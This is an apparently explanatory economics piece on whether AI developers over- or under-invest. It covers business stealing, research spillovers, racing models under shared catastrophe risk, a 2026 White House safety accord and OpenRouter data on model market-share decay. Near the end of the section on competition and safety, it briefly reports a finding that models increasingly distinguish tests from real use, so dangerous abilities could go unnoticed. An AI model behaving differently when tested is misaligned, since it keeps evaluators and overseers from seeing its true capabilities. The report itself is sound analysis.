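All the figures are releases per developer each year. Competing developers release more often than the cartel because of business stealing, but less often than the planner because buyers keep part of the benefit. The second gap is larger in every row. (The planner might want even more than 12 releases a year, but the game allows only one a month.)

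This supports the paper's main result only for the timing of releases, because research in the game advances at a fixed rate whatever the developers do. An industry could release its models too slowly and still spend too much on the research behind them.

The game also leaves out harm to anyone else, and it includes safety work only as part of the cost of a release. In our customer example, the gain to buyers that the developer doesn't collect exceeds the rivals' loss by $10,300. If the improvement also caused more than $10,300 a year in expected harm that the developer didn't have to pay for, the developer would have too much reason to invest rather than too little.

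A buyer's gain can also come at another buyer's expense. A software company, for example, would pay for a better model that helps it win a contract from a competitor. The paper treats the price of what buyers sell as fixed, so it leaves out both this second round of business stealing and the benefit to final customers if competition between software companies lowers prices.

### Research that other firms can use

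Rivals can also benefit from a developer's research by learning from it. The ratio of 0.74 leaves this out, but economists have measured it in other industries. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen studied US firms and tried to measure separately how much firms learn from others' research and how much they lose to competitors.

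The two are hard to separate because competitors often work on similar technology. The study therefore measures separately how close firms are in technology, based on whether they patent in the same fields, and in product markets, based on whether they sell in the same industries. A phone battery maker can learn from a car battery maker without competing with it, and two phone makers may compete for the same customers using different technology.

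Each measure runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical proportions. If one firm has half its patents in batteries and half in motors, and another has all of its patents in batteries, they score 0.71. For each firm, Bloom and colleagues add up other firms' research twice, weighting it once by closeness in technology and once by closeness in product markets. They compare changes in these two totals with changes in the firm's market value, patents, productivity and research spending.

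A boom in one field could raise every firm's research and productivity together, even if no firm learned from another. To account for this, the study uses changes in federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others. It finds that firms learned from each other's research and also lost business to rivals that did more of it, but the gains from learning were much larger than the losses. Research returned 55% a year to the economy and 21% to the firm that paid for it.

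Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and the sample from 705 firms to 1,985. The return to the economy was about the same, at 57.7%, while the return to the firm was lower, at 13.6%. Their formulas let us split both returns into parts:

| Yearly return on research | To the firm | To the economy |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own extra output | 3.5% | 3.5% |
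| Output taken from rivals | 10.1% | – |
| Other firms' output from what they learn | – | 54.2% |
| Total | 13.6% | 57.7% |

The study implies that firms do far too little research, even though about three quarters of the firm's return comes at its rivals' expense. Business stealing therefore doesn't by itself show that firms over-invest, even when it is most of the reason they invest.

The split depends on the assumption that half of the market value rivals lose reflects lower output and half reflects lower prices. If all of it reflected lower output, the firm's return would rise to 23.7%, still less than half the return to the economy. The calculation also treats all firms as equal in size and equally connected, a simplification that may matter more in an industry with a few very large developers.

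How much of this carries over to AI is uncertain. The patent data end in 2006, long before today's models. Developers that keep their methods secret pass on less knowledge, although rivals can still hire their researchers or study how their models behave. The original study also found lower social returns for smaller firms, because they tend to work in technical niches where fewer others can use their research. Leading AI developers, by contrast, work on many of the same problems, so others could use much of what they learn.

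If AI developers do learn a lot from one another, that would strengthen the case from Zhang and colleagues, because their model includes buyers' surplus but not what rivals learn. The studies of US firms do include what rivals learn, but they are based on firms' output, which leaves out most of what buyers gain beyond the price.

Lucking and colleagues find that, since the mid-1990s, firms have tended to do more research when their product-market rivals do, and that this link has grown stronger. This fits less well with the model of AI demand, in which a rival's progress usually makes further improvement less valuable. AI developers may differ from other firms, or the model may leave out some of the pressure to keep up.

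### Comparing the two estimates

*The AI investment race* estimates that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient level, which seems to contradict the ratio of 0.74. But much of the difference could come from how the two estimates treat buyers.

In the three-firm contest from the last section, with e at 0.5, the last unit of spending raised the firms' combined revenue by only 0.6. If buyers also gain 0.4 that they don't pay for, that unit is worth exactly what it costs. The firms then spend the right amount, and this happens when buyers' surplus is two thirds of revenue, because 0.4 is two thirds of 0.6. The firms spend 278 in every row below, but the best level changes:

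| Buyers' surplus as a share of revenue | Best total spending | Actual spending as a multiple of best |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 2.8 |
| 33% | 178 | 1.6 |
| 67% | 278 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 400 | 0.7 |
| 150% | 625 | 0.4 |

The last row matches the drug companies in the first example, whose surplus was one and a half times what they paid. With that much surplus uncollected, three firms in a race that looks wasteful would still spend less than half of the best amount.

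We can put our customer example on roughly the same scale. The improvement raises the developers' combined revenue by $41,000, with $14,000 coming from the outside option's former customers and $27,000 from extra use. Buyers gain $39,600 beyond what they pay, which is about 97% of the new revenue and above the two-thirds mark. On this measure, even the contest would have too little investment.

The surplus buyers must get for the firms' spending to be right depends on e, which measures how much extra spending enlarges the prize. If e is 0.7, the surplus needs to be only 29% of revenue. If e is 0.3, it needs to be 156%, so a surplus of 97% would mean the firms are spending too much. Whether AI developers over-invest therefore depends on both how much buyers gain and how quickly the returns to more spending shrink.

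If the multiple of 1.5 in *The AI investment race* leaves out buyers' surplus, a modest surplus could offset it. In the simple contest with e at 0.5, the surplus would have to equal 22% of revenue. Offsetting the paper's higher multiple of about three would take 73% of revenue. These figures are only illustrative, because the paper's model is more complex.

The two papers also study different kinds of investment. The contest is about the capital firms commit to AI, such as chips, while the ratio of 0.74 is about making a model more capable. Firms could build too many data centres and still do too little to improve their models. In that case, both papers could be right, and a policy that discouraged all AI spending would reduce the overbuilding but also cut the work on models that was already too low.

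They also assume different kinds of competition. In a winner-take-most contest, a tiny lead can decide which firm gets one of the few dominant positions, so firms may spend heavily on an improvement that buyers hardly notice. Under the logit rule, a firm with a tiny lead gains only a few extra customers.

The OpenRouter data fall somewhere in between. Three developers each kept more than 5% of paid revenue throughout the last year of the data that Zhang and colleagues used to estimate demand, but Anthropic earned the most revenue in 106 of 116 weeks. Current shares also can't show what firms expect. A company that believes only two or three developers will survive may invest as if it were in a winner-take-most contest, even if the market later has room for ten.

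## The case that shared danger matters more than the amount spent

The argument that AI developers invest too much and the argument that they invest too little both compare spending with what buyers and rivals gain or lose, and both leave out harm from the models themselves. Some AI researchers worry that a very capable system could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. If faster development makes this more likely, competition could do great harm even in a market that creates a lot of value.

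Suppose three developers each expect future profits of 100. (The numbers in this section are invented unless the text names a source.) One of them can speed up its research, which would earn it 5 and give buyers another 5 that they don't pay for. None of this gain comes from rivals, so it is all frontier creation. But faster research would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and a catastrophe would wipe out all three developers' profits and cost everyone else 1,000.

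The developer speeds up because it earns 5 while putting only 2 of its own profits at risk. Society as a whole gains 10 but expects to lose 26, with 6 of that loss falling on developers and 20 on everyone else. Business stealing makes the developer even more willing to speed up. If doing so also took 4 from rivals, it would accept an added risk of 6 points, which it would otherwise reject.

*Shared hazard* is the risk of a catastrophe that would harm every developer, whichever one caused it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model of a race under this risk, in which developers cut back on safety because finishing first is valuable. Each developer in that model makes a single choice. Newer models quantify the trade-off between safety and finishing first, or let developers respond to each other over time.

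### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three racing developers with the same three under a rule that binds them all. The model covers a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can do the engineering work of building AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer always puts 5% of its computing capacity into safety research and chooses how to split the rest between research on stronger models and serving customers.

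Computing capacity doubles every six months regardless of what developers choose, and a developer that slows down gives more of that capacity to customers. A fast developer and a slow one can therefore spend the same amount of money.

Slowing down gives safety research more time, and the findings reduce the danger at every later stage. Slowing down also means more months with models that are already dangerous. In Gan's baseline, the first effect is about four times as large as the second, so delay makes the takeoff period safer.

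Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period. If the total is H, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 1.39 means a 75% chance. Lowering the total by 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3%, would reduce the chance to about 73%.

The *racing hurdle* is the reduction in hazard that would make a racing developer accept one more month of delay. It has three parts:

| Reason to hurry | Part of the hurdle (% a month) |
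|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 |
| Uncounted hazard | 0.50 |
| Contest | 7.5 |
| Racing hurdle | 8.3 |

Discounting is the simplest, because profits that arrive a month later are worth 0.25% less today.

Developers compete for a commercial prize that one of them wins at the end. A month's head start raises a developer's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 35%. The prize makes up half of each developer's expected earnings, so the head start raises those earnings by about 2.5%. Waiting a month therefore reduces those earnings by 2.75%, including discounting.

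The uncounted hazard arises because each developer causes only a third of the danger. If it waits alone, the hazard falls by a third of what it would if all three waited. The full reduction has to be three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before waiting is worthwhile. For N developers, the formula is:

racing hurdle = N × discount rate + contest sensitivity × (N − 1) × prize share

Contest sensitivity, here about 7.5%, is how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds against a rival. The prize share, here one half, is the prize as a fraction of everything the developers compete for or already own.

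Under a common rule, all three developers use the same research share. None of them gets ahead, and each month of delay brings the full reduction in hazard, so the only hurdle is the 0.25% from discounting.

Gan calls the contest part business stealing, because a developer that improves its own odds of winning lowers the others' odds without making the prize larger. It concerns a future prize, whereas the rent-shifting term in the payoff formula concerns installed revenue.

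These hurdles lead to very different speeds:

| | Research share of computing | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing both forces lowers the risk from 75% to 6%, but the contest's share of that drop depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12%, which is 91% of the drop. If developers first count all the hazard they add, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterward accounts for the remaining 39% of the drop. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

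The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as large a reduction in hazard to offset any gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Once it counts all the hazard, competition for the prize adds 2.5 to the required reduction instead of 7.5.

If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when Gan removes it second, for an average of 44%. The uncounted hazard therefore explains more of the gap than the contest does.

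### How far to trust these numbers

Gan's paper assumes that racing developers put half their computing into research and sets the contest's sensitivity to produce that result, rather than measuring how much a head start improves a developer's odds. At a 50% research share, another month of delay would reduce the hazard by 8.3%. Discounting and the uncounted hazard can offset only 0.75 percentage points of that, so the paper attributes the remaining 7.5 to the contest. The contest's weight is therefore partly a residual, and would include the effect of any other reason to hurry that the model leaves out, such as revenue from customers during the takeoff period.

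Developers might also hurry because they think the danger is small. If the risk at full speed were 10%, a month of delay would reduce the hazard by only 0.63%. Even with no prize to fight over, developers would demand a 0.75% reduction, so they would put more than half their computing into research. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%, although these are estimates of the overall risk, which should be lower than the risk at full speed. Fast development alone is therefore weak evidence that developers are fighting over a prize.

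The 18 months, the 75%, and the figure Gan uses to work out how much safety research helps all come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. These are judgments, and the last one matters most. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add months of exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

The common rule looks extreme. Developers could finish in 69 months with so little research only because their computing capacity would grow nearly 3,000-fold in the meantime. It isn't clear who would pay for that growth if models improved so slowly. A milder rule that delays the end by at most 12 months gives a takeoff of 30 months and a 47% risk.

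The rule also maximises only the developers' joint payoff. Counting what buyers lose by waiting for better models would favour more speed, while counting the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else would favour less.

But the case for slowing down doesn't depend on the contest's exact weight. Even in the 25% version, a common rule cuts the risk to 3.8%. The cause of the race matters more for choosing a remedy. If developers are racing mainly because they underestimate the danger, a policy that only shrinks the prize would do little.

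### Racing at an expected loss

Tan goes further than Gan and argues that shared danger doesn't deter developers at all. In Tan's two-player race to deploy a powerful AI system, suppose deployment costs 10 and the winner takes a prize of 100. The system has an 80% chance of being safe, and if it isn't, each side loses 500. A player then expects:

| | Goes first | Lets the other go first |
|---|---|---|
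| Prize | 80 | 0 |
| Cost | −10 | 0 |
| Loss from catastrophe | −100 | −100 |
| Total | −30 | −100 |

Both players would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather go first than let the other do so, by a margin of 70. The danger is the same in both columns, so it doesn't affect the margin. If a catastrophe cost 5,000 instead of 500, the totals would be −930 and −1,000, still 70 apart.

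Players deploy at an expected loss over a range of prizes that Tan calls the *suicide region*. In this example, the region runs from 12.5, above which a player will go first, to 137.5, above which going first has a positive expected value. A worse catastrophe raises the upper limit but not the lower one, so the region grows. A planner who counted both sides' losses would wait until the prize was worth 262.5.

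Players who trust their own safety work more than their rival's have even more reason to hurry. Suppose each thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and the other's only 70%. The expected loss from letting the other go first is then 150, and the margin rises from 70 to 120. This extra 50 does grow with the size of the catastrophe, so the players most worried about the danger may race the hardest.

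Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people.) They find that above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In an article from the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

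Tan's cancellation works if the rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system when a player holds back. If holding back delayed deployment by a year, and safety improved during that year, the two losses would no longer be equal. In Gan's model, developers can reduce the danger by slowing down, though each causes only a third of it. The two models therefore differ on whether one developer's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely or only changes who causes it.

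Tan's model also starts with the players already in the race. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that starts before the race begins. In that model, restraint can last if the danger outweighs the advantage of moving first.

### When danger slows developers down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two developers that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and danger begins when the leading AI model gets ahead of it. *Racing* means developing at full speed. *Pacing* means keeping level with safety knowledge, which the paper assumes involves no danger.

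The outcome depends on the *effective hazard*, a single rate of disaster that summarises how dangerous it would be to race. Two cutoffs divide the cases:

lower cutoff = (1 − safety speed) × (own gain − rival's damage)

upper cutoff = (1 − safety speed) × own gain

Safety speed is how fast safety advances compared with a developer at full speed. Own gain is the rate at which a developer's progress raises its profit, and rival's damage is the rate at which the other's progress lowers it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, these three numbers are 0.5, 2 and 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0:

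| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

(The table covers strategies that depend only on how far each developer and safety have come, and not on past behaviour.)

In the middle range of danger, two developers that start even would both earn more by pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. The width of this range is (1 − safety speed) × rival's damage. If one developer's progress took nothing from the other, the range would disappear. So business stealing can keep a race going at levels of danger where both developers would rather stop racing.

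The temptation to race can be slight. In one example, a developer with a small lead faces a rival that always races. Pausing until the rival caught up would earn the developer only about 1.5% less than racing on, but that difference is enough to make it race.

More danger makes restraint easier here, unlike in Tan's model, because a developer that pulls ahead increases the danger to itself. But the developers have to know how large the danger is. They also consider only their own profits, so a danger too small to stop them from racing might still be far too large for everyone else.

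Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose rivals see a developer's new models only at release, six months after it builds them. If safety advances at half of full speed, a developer that secretly races can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. When the effective hazard is in the middle range, pacing then lasts only if the delay is short enough. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long the delay is.

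### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also push firms to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that use the same AI model in their products, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency that runs it faces fines or a damaged reputation. Each firm can reduce these accidents by paying for more safety training.

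A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Suppose three firms sell products that are halfway between unrelated and identical. Under Tsoy's formulas, if a cut in one firm's accident costs raises the industry's total profit by $1, that firm's profit rises by $1.67 and its rivals' combined profit falls by $0.67. Each firm therefore spends more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The same business stealing makes developers over-invest in the contest model, but here the extra money goes to safety.

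The result depends on each firm bearing the consequences of its own accidents. A travel agency can win customers from a competitor embarrassed by its own chatbot, but no developer would gain from a catastrophe that ended the whole industry. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks from the analysis.

Also, the competing firms in Tsoy's main model buy AI rather than develop it. The only developer has no rivals, and it may spend too little on safety because its customers don't pay for the full benefit. Even among the buyers, more competition doesn't always mean more safety, because each firm earns less as more enter and may cut its safety spending. Each still spends more than would maximise the industry's profit.

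A developer whose model often gave dangerous medical advice would probably lose customers to safer rivals. Competition could therefore improve the safety that buyers notice while weakening protection against a catastrophe.

It is unclear how far these two kinds of safety overlap. Tan argues that smaller disasters and existential ones have the same underlying cause, AI systems whose goals don't match what people want. If so, work that prevents the smaller ones should also help prevent existential ones. But a developer can fix visible mistakes and miss deeper ones. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

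### What would slow a race

**One developer's restraint** does little in Gan's model. If one of the three developers cuts its research to the level that a rule binding all of them would set, the others slow down only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the rule would achieve. Whether rivals slow down at all depends on the size of the prize. In Gan's baseline, they don't respond to a small cut from an even start.

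Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris, their model predicts that rivals will slow down if one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously. They also see a role for a government-backed project that puts safety first, because it could encourage private firms to be more careful.

A common rule removes both the contest and the uncounted hazard, but every developer has a reason to break it. Under the rule, another month of delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25%, and a racing developer would wait only for a reduction of at least 8.3%. In Gan's model, a promise to follow the rule would therefore not last without enforcement. A national rule would also leave foreign developers free to race.

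Developers may want such a rule for their own benefit. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and the heads of several rivals soon voiced support. They also cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms. That fear is reasonable, since the rule in Gan's model maximises the developers' joint payoff, much as a cartel would. In the release game by Zhang and colleagues, a cartel released models too slowly for buyers. A common rule is therefore an improvement only if the benefit of reducing the danger outweighs the harm from delaying progress.

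**Consolidation** reduces the number of developers competing for the prize. Gan's results for different numbers are:

| Developers | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |

These figures assume that the number of developers doesn't change the total danger at a given research share. If each new developer adds its own danger, research shares can fall as more enter, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can lower the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms.

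Having fewer developers could also raise prices and leave buyers with fewer alternatives if one developer fails. Going from five developers to four would probably do buyers little harm, but it would not reduce the danger in Gan's table, where developers race at the maximum speed in both cases. Going from three to two reduces the danger more but is also more likely to harm buyers.

**Publishing findings** slows developers to the common-rule pace in Gan's model if everyone shares every discovery immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and each developer fully accounts for the danger its research adds to. Publication is useful here because firms have less incentive to do research that rivals can use for free. Economists usually worry that this effect leads to too little research.

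In practice, a developer could delay publication or keep some of its work private, which would restore part of the contest. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings. Gan's model covers only the danger from AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, so it leaves out people who might use published methods to cause harm. Releasing an open-weight model is a different remedy, because others can run the model without learning how its developer built it.

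**Liability and prize-sharing** change what Tan's players gain by going first. A regulator could require a developer to deposit money before deployment, and could keep the money if the developer deployed without an independent safety certificate. In our example, the deposit would have to be 1,000 to make developers match the planner's choice. That is twice each side's loss from a catastrophe and ten times the prize. Tan accepts that no company could cover twice the loss from a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller deposits would still help, especially against disasters that people would survive.

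Alternatively, the players could agree in advance to share the prize. In our example, the loser would have to receive about 48% of it. Sharing that much would nearly end the contest, but it would also give each player much less reason to develop the system.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, whose AI business is xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead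 of regulating them.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| By the end of | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
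| December 2026 | Appointed an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Published a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Set the minimum standards that those controls must meet |
| January 2027 | Convened independent board members to check that it is keeping the accord (a goal, not a firm promise) |

The controls should, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such controls address a real danger, but they don't change what a developer gains by being first.

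Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on research and no penalties. It could still make the race safer. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though developers would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share, a common rule would reduce the risk to 4%. These figures show only what more safety research could do, because the model doesn't measure how well audits work.

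The auditors could also help in a way Gan's model doesn't capture. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in AI developers could report on models before release, so that a rival could no longer build a lead in secret. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, and Stan notes that it sets no deadline for finishing the audits. An auditor who reports only to the company might catch a dangerous model, but would not reassure the company's rivals that they can safely slow down.

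## How fast revenue follows capability

Business stealing depends on buyers switching between developers. Zhang and colleagues measured this switching in the most detail, tracking weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026.

### How quickly a model loses its share

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each *version* handles, where a version is a trained model with its own name and release date. Zhang and colleagues multiplied these numbers by posted prices to get revenue for 358 versions from 41 developers. They also combined the results of 40 benchmarks into one capability index, measured in standard deviations across paid models. The best available model improved by about one standard deviation a year.

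A trained model doesn't wear out, so an old version loses revenue share when buyers have better alternatives. For versions in the top tenth of capability at launch, the typical version's share of revenue halved in 12 weeks, fell by three quarters in 20 weeks, and fell by about 96% in a year. These periods start four weeks after a version first appeared, to give buyers time to adopt it. OpenAI's GPT-4o rose to 18% of paid revenue and was below 1% a year after its launch.

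Zhang and colleagues looked inside 277 applications and found that they were replacing old versions with new ones at about the same pace as the whole marketplace. These losses were therefore not just the result of applications built on old models shrinking while newer applications grew. A strong new version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of its release. Most of the work took longer to move, and about half of the eventual shift happened in the first five and a half weeks.

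### Who takes the lost share

Rivals release new models too often for researchers to tell who takes a version's share by watching what happens after each release. The four leading versions that Zhang and colleagues examined each faced between 48 and 74 comparable rival releases. Across all versions, share fell by 23% on average in the four weeks after such a release, and by 21% in the rare four-week stretches without one.

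They therefore used the logit rule to work out who gained the share that each version lost. Under this rule, a version's share is its appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on offer. To measure how fast the total grows, they needed versions whose appeal stays constant, and chose those at least 26 weeks old whose price had not changed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one of these old versions falls from 10% of the market to 5%. If its appeal hasn't changed, the total appeal of all versions must have doubled, say from 100 points to 200. Another version that fell from 20% to 10% must then have kept its appeal of 20 points. If newer rival versions account for 80 of the 100 added points, they took 80% of the share that each of these two versions lost.

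The method overstates the effect of rivals if the old version's appeal was falling. If it had dropped by a fifth, total appeal would have grown only to 160, and the other version's appeal would have fallen from 20 to 16. About a third of the other version's decline would then come from its own loss of appeal.

With the real data, newer rival versions took 84% of the share that a strong version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer versions took 14%, and price changes accounted for almost nothing. If buyers switch more readily between one developer's versions than between developers, the figure for the developer's own versions rises to 36%, while the rivals' figure falls only to 79%. (The two can add up to more than 100% because other changes would have raised the version's share.)

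These averages come from only 28 versions, and the 95% interval for the rivals' part runs from 63% to 112%. The estimate also depends on how old the comparison versions must be. Any minimum age from 12 to 45 weeks puts the rivals' part between 76% and 90%, but a minimum of one year lowers it to 53%. Few versions were that old in the early part of the data, so the lower figure comes from a selected sample. It is still a reason to treat "four fifths" as a central estimate that could be considerably too high.

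### How strongly buyers respond to capability

Zhang and colleagues estimated how sensitive market share is to capability by comparing versions from the same developer, adjusting for price, speed and other features. Their estimate of 2.74 means one extra standard deviation of capability multiplies a version's share, relative to the outside option, by e^2.74, or about 15. A version with 1% of the market would rise to about 13.5%. This is slightly less than a fifteenfold increase because the version's gain shrinks everyone else's share.

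The best available model improves by 0.15 standard deviations, equivalent to the 0.4 step in the earlier examples, in less than two months. A developer can therefore lose a lead of that size within two months.

The estimate would be too high if models with better test scores were also better in ways the tests don't measure, such as reliability. Controlling for anything about a developer that changes from quarter to quarter barely changes the estimate. Measuring capability only with tests of models working as agents lowers it to 2.0, which would multiply share by about seven instead of fifteen. Buyers also seem to have become less responsive after May 2025, possibly because more of the work went to a few top versions with similar capability. Even at the lower figures, a noticeable improvement would move a lot of revenue on OpenRouter.

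Share sensitivity also predicts how fast an ageing version should decline:

yearly decline = share sensitivity × (1 − own share) × yearly growth in rivals' capability

The result is in *log points*, where a decline of x leaves a fraction e^(−x) of the original share. A strong version has on average 1.6% of the market in its first year, so the formula gives 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or 2.78 log points, which would leave it with about 6% of its original share. In the method based on old versions, which uses neither share sensitivity nor the growth in capability, the version's competitors, including its developer's own newer models, account for a decline of 2.56 log points, which would leave about 8%. The two results are close, although both calculations use the logit rule and the same sales data.

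The formula also applies to a whole developer. If a developer with 27% of the OpenRouter market stopped releasing models while its rivals kept improving, it would lose about 87% of its share in a year.

### Programming, role-play and translation

Buyers don't chase capability equally in every kind of work. OpenRouter sorts requests by use, which let Zhang and colleagues repeat the analysis within each one. The table shows how long a strong version takes to lose half of its share of the tokens in a category, next to the time their formula predicts:

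| Use | Part of classified usage | Share sensitivity | Predicted time to halve | Actual time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 3.0 | 12 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Science | 10% | 1.7 | 18 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 2.2 | 18 weeks | 29 weeks |
| Translation | 1% | 1.8 | 22 weeks | No decline |

The formula gets the average rate of decline across all twelve uses about right, even for versions released after the period used to estimate share sensitivity. It is less reliable for individual uses, and it fails completely for translation.

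Part of the reason is that buyers are slow to adopt new models for translation and role-play. A version can keep gaining users for most of its first year, which hides some of the later decline. In 2026, versions more than a year old handled 12% of translation work but only 0.2% of programming.

Older models may also be good enough. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the models that buyers chose for different uses in late 2025. On an index of test scores, the models they used averaged 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation, while the best available scored above 0.7. Translation buyers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens. If a cheap model already translates a product description correctly, the buyer gains little from a stronger one.

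Business stealing is therefore likely to be strongest in programming. Programming makes up half of OpenRouter's classified usage but probably much less of the wider economy's use of AI, so a figure for the whole marketplace overstates how quickly buyers abandon models elsewhere. Factors other than capability also affect how long models keep their share. Share responds more to capability in role-play than in science, yet role-play models keep their share for about twice as long.

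### Losing share in a growing market

A version can lose nearly all of its market share and still earn almost as much as before if the market grows fast enough. Total paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical strong version's first year. Among the 28 versions still on sale at the end of that year, median revenue had fallen by 8%, even though share had fallen by more than 90%.

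This comparison overstates how well the old versions did, for two reasons. It leaves out versions that developers had already withdrawn, and OpenRouter's revenue grew much faster than that of the largest developers. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78% if the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue. That range is probably the better guide to what a large developer should expect.

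The distinction also matters for business stealing. If a developer earns $40 million in a $100 million market, and a rival's new model brings in $60 million from work that nobody was using AI for, the first developer's share drops from 40% to 25%, but it still earns $40 million. The accounting method would count the drop as share taken by the rival, although the rival took no revenue from the first developer.

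Rivals take four fifths of the lost share, but some of their gains come from growth in the market, so this finding doesn't mean they stole four fifths of anyone's revenue. How much of their gain counts as business stealing depends on what the new buyers would have done otherwise. The older model's developer lost potential revenue from buyers who would have chosen its model, but not from those who wouldn't have bought AI at all.

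### Versions and leads

Besides a new version, research produces data, methods and trained models that the developer can reuse. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a version's revenue share falls by about 3.2 log points a year, while a developer's capability lead over the other leading developers shrinks by only 0.5 to 0.7 log points, or 39% to 50%.

Two investments that bring in the same amount at first can therefore be worth very different sums. Suppose each initially earns $100 million a year, and the interest rate is 10%. If the income shrinks as fast as a version's share, the investment is worth 100 / (3.2 + 0.1), or about $30 million. If it shrinks by 0.6 log points a year, like a lead, it is worth 100 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about $143 million. (Growth in the market would raise both values.)

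If a model wins buyers from a rival but its developer learns nothing from building it, it has to earn back its cost within months. Research that improves several later models can justify a much larger cost, but the developer has to keep releasing models to collect the income.

The slower rate is much less certain than the faster one. One version of the estimate, 0.74 log points a year, has a 90% interval from 0.17 to 1.42, and it measures capability rather than revenue. The extra revenue that developers earned after moving ahead did not measurably decline over the following year, but that estimate is also imprecise.

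### Do new models replace others or expand the market?

Before these measurements, Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used OpenRouter data to study where a new model's users come from. Some releases mostly drew usage from existing models, while others mostly attracted new usage. Many applications also used several models at once. Fradkin took this as a sign that models differ in ways buyers care about, which could let developers keep customers and pricing power despite rapid progress.

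Demirer and colleagues extended this work with more releases, comparing the use of leading models in the 20 days before and after each launch:

| New model | What happened to other models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one, with little effect on other developers |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | No clear replacement; total usage grew with it |
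| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 | Quickly won a large share while rivals' usage continued on its earlier path |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, on Microsoft's Azure | A steep fall in the share of firms using the two most popular existing models |

Price as well as quality contributed to Grok's success, because xAI subsidised the model and a popular coding application offered it for free. Some of Grok's usage might disappear if buyers had to pay full price.

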